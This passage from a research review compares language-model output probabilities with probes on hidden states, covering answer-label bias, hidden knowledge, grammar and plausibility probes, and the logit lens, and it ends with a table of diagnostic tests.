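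Arbitrary labels caused a different problem. When "B" meant that the conclusion followed and "A" meant that it didn't, the four-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options. The model almost always favoured the wrong label, which it couldn't have done without information about the right answer. Subtracting a constant from the margin doesn't correct this reversal.

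Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, report results that suggest a bias in the opposite direction. They studied OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public, and had the models judge whether their own answers were correct. The version with seven billion parameters produced these figures:

| Questions | Answers correct | Judgements correct | Score for calling every answer wrong |
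|---|---|---|---|
| Academic topics in the training text | 76% | 28% | 24% |
| Events after the training cutoff | 33% | 66% | 67% |

The last column follows from the first. It is so close to the model's actual scores that the model probably rejected nearly all of its own answers. The 32-billion-parameter version scored much higher, with 84% of its judgements correct on the academic questions. But 83% of its answers to those questions were correct, so accepting every answer would have scored almost as well. Ye and colleagues describe the models' judgements as reliable for material they were trained on, but a score this close to what accepting every answer would achieve doesn't show that.

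### Right answers that a model rarely writes

A constant bias can't explain every case where a probe does better than the output. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured knowledge of a fact by how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one. Both answers were to the same question, so any constant bias cancelled out.

They tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They scored each answer by its probability, by its probability corrected for length, and by the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. They then compared these three scores with a probe trained to recognise correct answers.

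One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW also makes an engine called the B58. Two answers were acceptable, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four were wrong, which gives eight pairs of one acceptable and one wrong answer. In Gemma 2, ranking the answers by their probability put three of the eight pairs in the right order. Ranking them by the probability of "True" got five right, and using the probe got all eight right.

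On average, the probe's score was 40% higher than the best of the other three. This is a relative gap, so going from 50% to 70% of pairs ranked correctly would count as 40% higher. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts. Some of these successes may be luck, since with four wrong candidates, a random order would put a single right answer first one time in five.

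Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge, while Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier studies called hidden knowledge was already in the model's output scores. A shifted threshold can't explain the 40% gap, because comparing answers cancels the shift. Competition between different wordings could lower the probability of "Volvo Buses", but it doesn't directly affect the probability of "True", and that probability also did worse than the probe. A misaligned readout fits the results better than either of these explanations.

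The probe may also have had an advantage because it learned from labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions, whereas the other scores used the models as they were. The definition of hidden knowledge also requires the internal score to beat every possible score based on the output. The researchers tested only three such scores, and a better one would shrink the gap.

A probe on generated answers may also detect how an answer looks rather than whether the model knows it is right. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions and tried to predict which were correct. For the four-billion-parameter model, predictions from ten visible features, such as length and completeness, had an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on hidden states. Wrong conclusions were often fragments, which made them easy to recognise. This objection is weaker for Gekhman and colleagues' questions,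 because the names of companies and spouses leave less room for such clues.

Ye and colleagues tested facts known to be in the models' training text. For rare facts, they report 84% separability in the hidden states but only 54% accuracy in the answers, with a smaller gap in larger models. Separability and accuracy are different measures, so the gap doesn't mean that the models encoded 30% of the facts but failed to give them as answers.

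### Earlier evidence about trained probes

*Cognitive Dissonance* had already examined these explanations in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared the models' answers with those of a probe, then combined the two by taking a weighted average of their probabilities. These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

| Questions | Model's answers | Probe | Combined |
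|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (general yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false statements) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of disagreement. In confabulation, the model is confident and wrong while the probe is uncertain. In heterogeneity, the model and the probe do better on different questions, so combining them can help. In "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The term follows earlier studies and doesn't imply that the model intends to mislead. Deception was common only on the CREAK dataset.

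Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration: its confidence more closely matched how often it was right. A shifted threshold could also have produced GPT-J's near-chance score on CREAK.

To measure how much labelled examples help, the researchers also trained GPT-2 XL itself on questions with correct answers and compared it with a probe on the original model. The trained model did better than the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but worse by 1.7 on BoolQ. A probe's lead over the original model's answers therefore overstates how much can be learned only from the hidden states. A fairer comparison would use the same labelled examples for the output scores, at least to set a threshold.

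### When sentence probabilities do better than a probe

The opposite disagreement is common in small models. Li and Kim fitted their simple grammar probe to sentences from linguistics articles and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP's minimal pairs. They counted the probe as right about a pair if it scored the grammatical sentence higher, so they could compare its accuracy directly with that of log probabilities.

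Across 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy ranged from 13.4 percentage points below that of the log probabilities to 6.9 points above. The difference tended to shift in the probe's favour as models grew, and its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.79. The averages combine grammar sets on which the probe did better for nearly every model with sets on which log probabilities nearly always did better.

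Part of the probe's weakness may come from its design. Li and Kim tested only the last layer. Their probe also used the hidden state at just one token, while a sentence's log probability adds up evidence from every token. A low score from this probe is therefore weak evidence that a small model's hidden states lack information about grammar.

The probe wasn't simply measuring probability either. In another experiment, Li and Kim fitted it to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If it had learned to detect probability, it should have failed on new sentences, but its average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Li and Kim conclude that probes and probabilities complement each other, and that relying on probabilities alone could underestimate what a model represents.

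*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with better probe scores also do better on minimal pairs. The probes tried to recover a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", for example, the tree links "keys", not "cabinet", to "rusty". The study applied three kinds of syntax probe to 32 models with up to eight billion parameters.

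None of the probes significantly predicted accuracy on BLiMP as a whole. When the researchers looked at 13 groups of grammatical phenomena separately, they found a significant relation only for words such as "himself" and "themselves". They distrusted even this result, because a control probe trained on similarities between word meanings could also predict accuracy on one of the grammar tasks.

With 32 models, only correlations above about 0.35 count as significant, so a comparison can easily miss a moderate relation. The reported statistics for one of the probes imply a correlation of about 0.28. But there was also little connection at the level of individual sentences. For four difficult sets of pairs, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe had found the link that seemed most relevant to the choice, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the sets, for most models,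 the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40% to 60% of pairs. If their results were unrelated and each was right half the time, they would match on 50%.

Agarwal and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer behavioural tests. Their results show that a good syntax probe score can't replace a test on minimal pairs, but not that the hidden states are irrelevant to the model's choices. The model may use grammatical information that doesn't take the form of a dependency tree, and the study didn't include any interventions.

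Both studies are mainly about grammar, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to meaning. BLiMP's sets for quantifiers and words like "ever" involve meaning, and Agarwal and colleagues found no significant relation there either, but the probes were for syntax. A comparable study of meaning would train probes for semantic roles, such as who bought what, and test whether the probes' scores predict accuracy on the laptop and nanny pairs.

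### Similar probabilities from different layers

Two models can also agree in their outputs while their hidden states develop differently. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2, RoBERTa and a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, using the sentence beginnings that Jacobs and Grobol also studied. The final probabilities that GPT-2 and Pythia gave to people's answers correlated at 0.92.

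To see how the probabilities developed, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout directly to hidden states from earlier layers. The probabilities of people's answers rose gradually from layer to layer in Pythia, but changed sharply just before the output in GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

The most probable tokens in the earlier layers differed too. For a text about Easter Island's ecosystem, the most probable tokens in an early layer of Pythia were strings of brackets and other symbols. Those in a late layer of GPT-2 were "the", "a" and "an", and those in a middle layer of RoBERTa were words such as "fragmentation" and "contamination".

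Buxó-Lugo and colleagues relate this to multiple realizability, the idea that different mechanisms can produce the same result. They object to treating surprisals from different models as interchangeable in theories of human reading. The same reasoning applies to plausibility tests, since two models could get the same laptop pairs right even if one had learned only that buyers are usually people and the other had learned more about the event.

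The logit lens gives limited evidence about what each layer contains, because it assumes that earlier layers encode words in the same form as the last layer, which may not be true. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same matrix to read tokens in and to turn hidden states into token scores, while Pythia uses separate matrices. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues think this difference explains the strange candidates in Pythia's early layers. Those layers may therefore contain the same kind of information as GPT-2's, but in a form that the final readout can't decode. Making the same intervention in both models would better test whether they use the same information.

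### Comparing probabilities and probes on plausibility

Lepori and colleagues offer the closest comparison on meaning. They compared their difference vectors, which point from one category of event to another, with log probabilities on the same pairs of sentences. A vector was correct if it ordered the two hidden states correctly, and the log probabilities were correct if the more plausible sentence had the higher total log probability. The test pairs came from three datasets they hadn't used to compute the vectors.

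In the five models with at least two billion parameters, the vectors matched or outperformed log probabilities for every pair of categories. In the six smaller models, the results were mixed, and log probabilities were better at separating probable events from inconceivable ones. Li and Kim found a similar difference between small and large models for grammar, although Lepori and colleagues tested far fewer models.

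In some pairs, the impossible sentence contains the more related word, as in "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" and the same sentence with "microscope". The log probabilities systematically favoured the impossible sentence, but the vectors were reliable. On the laptop pairs, where both sentences contain the same words, both methods did well. The below-chance scores that Michaelov and colleagues found on "guest" and "medication" therefore don't show that a model lacks information about which event is possible. The model may have that information even when relatedness affects its predictions more.

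Success on the traveler and microscope sentences may not require a direction that specifically represents possibility. As a control, Lepori and colleagues tested principal components, the directions along which hidden states vary most in ordinary text, and used labelled pairs to choose the best one. These also did well on the traveler and microscope sentences, but only the difference vectors did well on both those sentences and the laptop pairs.

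The study then compared both measures with people's judgements. For each event, Lepori and colleagues predicted the share of people who would call it possible, using either three difference vectors or the sentence's log probability. These are the results for Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters:

| "Someone is about to" | People | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
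| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The predictions from log probability hardly change, even between cleaning a car and cleaning a cloud. The vectors follow people's judgements much more closely, including their disagreement about staying awake for five days. The vectors also predicted all three sets of human judgements better than log probability did.

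This comparison puts log probability at a disadvantage. The sentences are scored one at a time, so the effects of length and word frequency don't cancel, and a score that corrects for them might do better. The vectors also supply three numbers instead of one, but that alone can't explain their success, because three random directions or three principal components gave worse predictions.

The vectors may still reflect something simpler than the categories they are meant to represent. The vector from impossible to inconceivable events was related to how easily people could picture what a sentence described. Lepori and colleagues suggest that people may use imagination to distinguish these categories. But many of the inconceivable sentences put an abstract noun where a physical object belongs, and a sigh is harder to picture than a freezer, so the vector could partly reflect how concrete the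 nouns are. Testing it on inconceivable events that involve only physical objects would help separate these explanations.

During training, OLMo's hidden states separated inconceivable events from the rest first and improbable from impossible events last, and surprisal shows the same order. However, the vectors worked better in larger models, while *Shades of Zero* had found that surprisal changed little with size. A researcher who looked only at surprisal could therefore miss an improvement inside the model.

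### Choosing the next test

The table lists possible results of testing a model on the same material in several ways. "Pairs" means comparing the log probabilities of the two sentences in each minimal pair. The explanations are the most likely given these studies, but other causes are possible.

| Result | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs and probe succeed, but the model gives nearly the same answer about every single sentence | Shifted threshold | Subtract the median margin on a balanced set and see whether accuracy rises |
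| Forced choice succeeds, but written answers fail | The model doesn't keep to the answer format | Count the unusable answers and score the rest separately |
| Probe succeeds, but pairs are near 50% | The readout misses the information, or the probe learned a shortcut | Run the probe's controls, then shift the hidden states along its direction and see whether the preference changes |
| Probe succeeds, but pairs are well below 50% | Relatedness or another cue outweighs the difference in meaning | Report separately the pairs in which the wrong word fits the topic |
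| Answers to direct questions are well below chance | The model has reversed the answer labels, or has a strong bias towards one answer | Swap the labels, then replace them with meaningful words |
| Pairs succeed, but the probe fails | The probe uses the wrong layer or looks for the wrong property, or the pairs contain word cues | Try other layers and probes, and run simple word-counting programs on the pairs |
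| Pairs and probe succeed on different items | The two methods depend on different information | Combine their scores, then remove the probe's direction and see which pairs change |
| Pairs and probe succeed on the same items | The same internal state may affect both, or both may depend on the same shortcut | Test new wordings and constructions, then intervene on the state |
| Pairs and probe both fail | The information is missing or undetected, or the items are faulty | Have people judge the items, then try easier items and another probe |
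| Two models get similar scores | They may use the same information or different information | Make the same intervention in both models |
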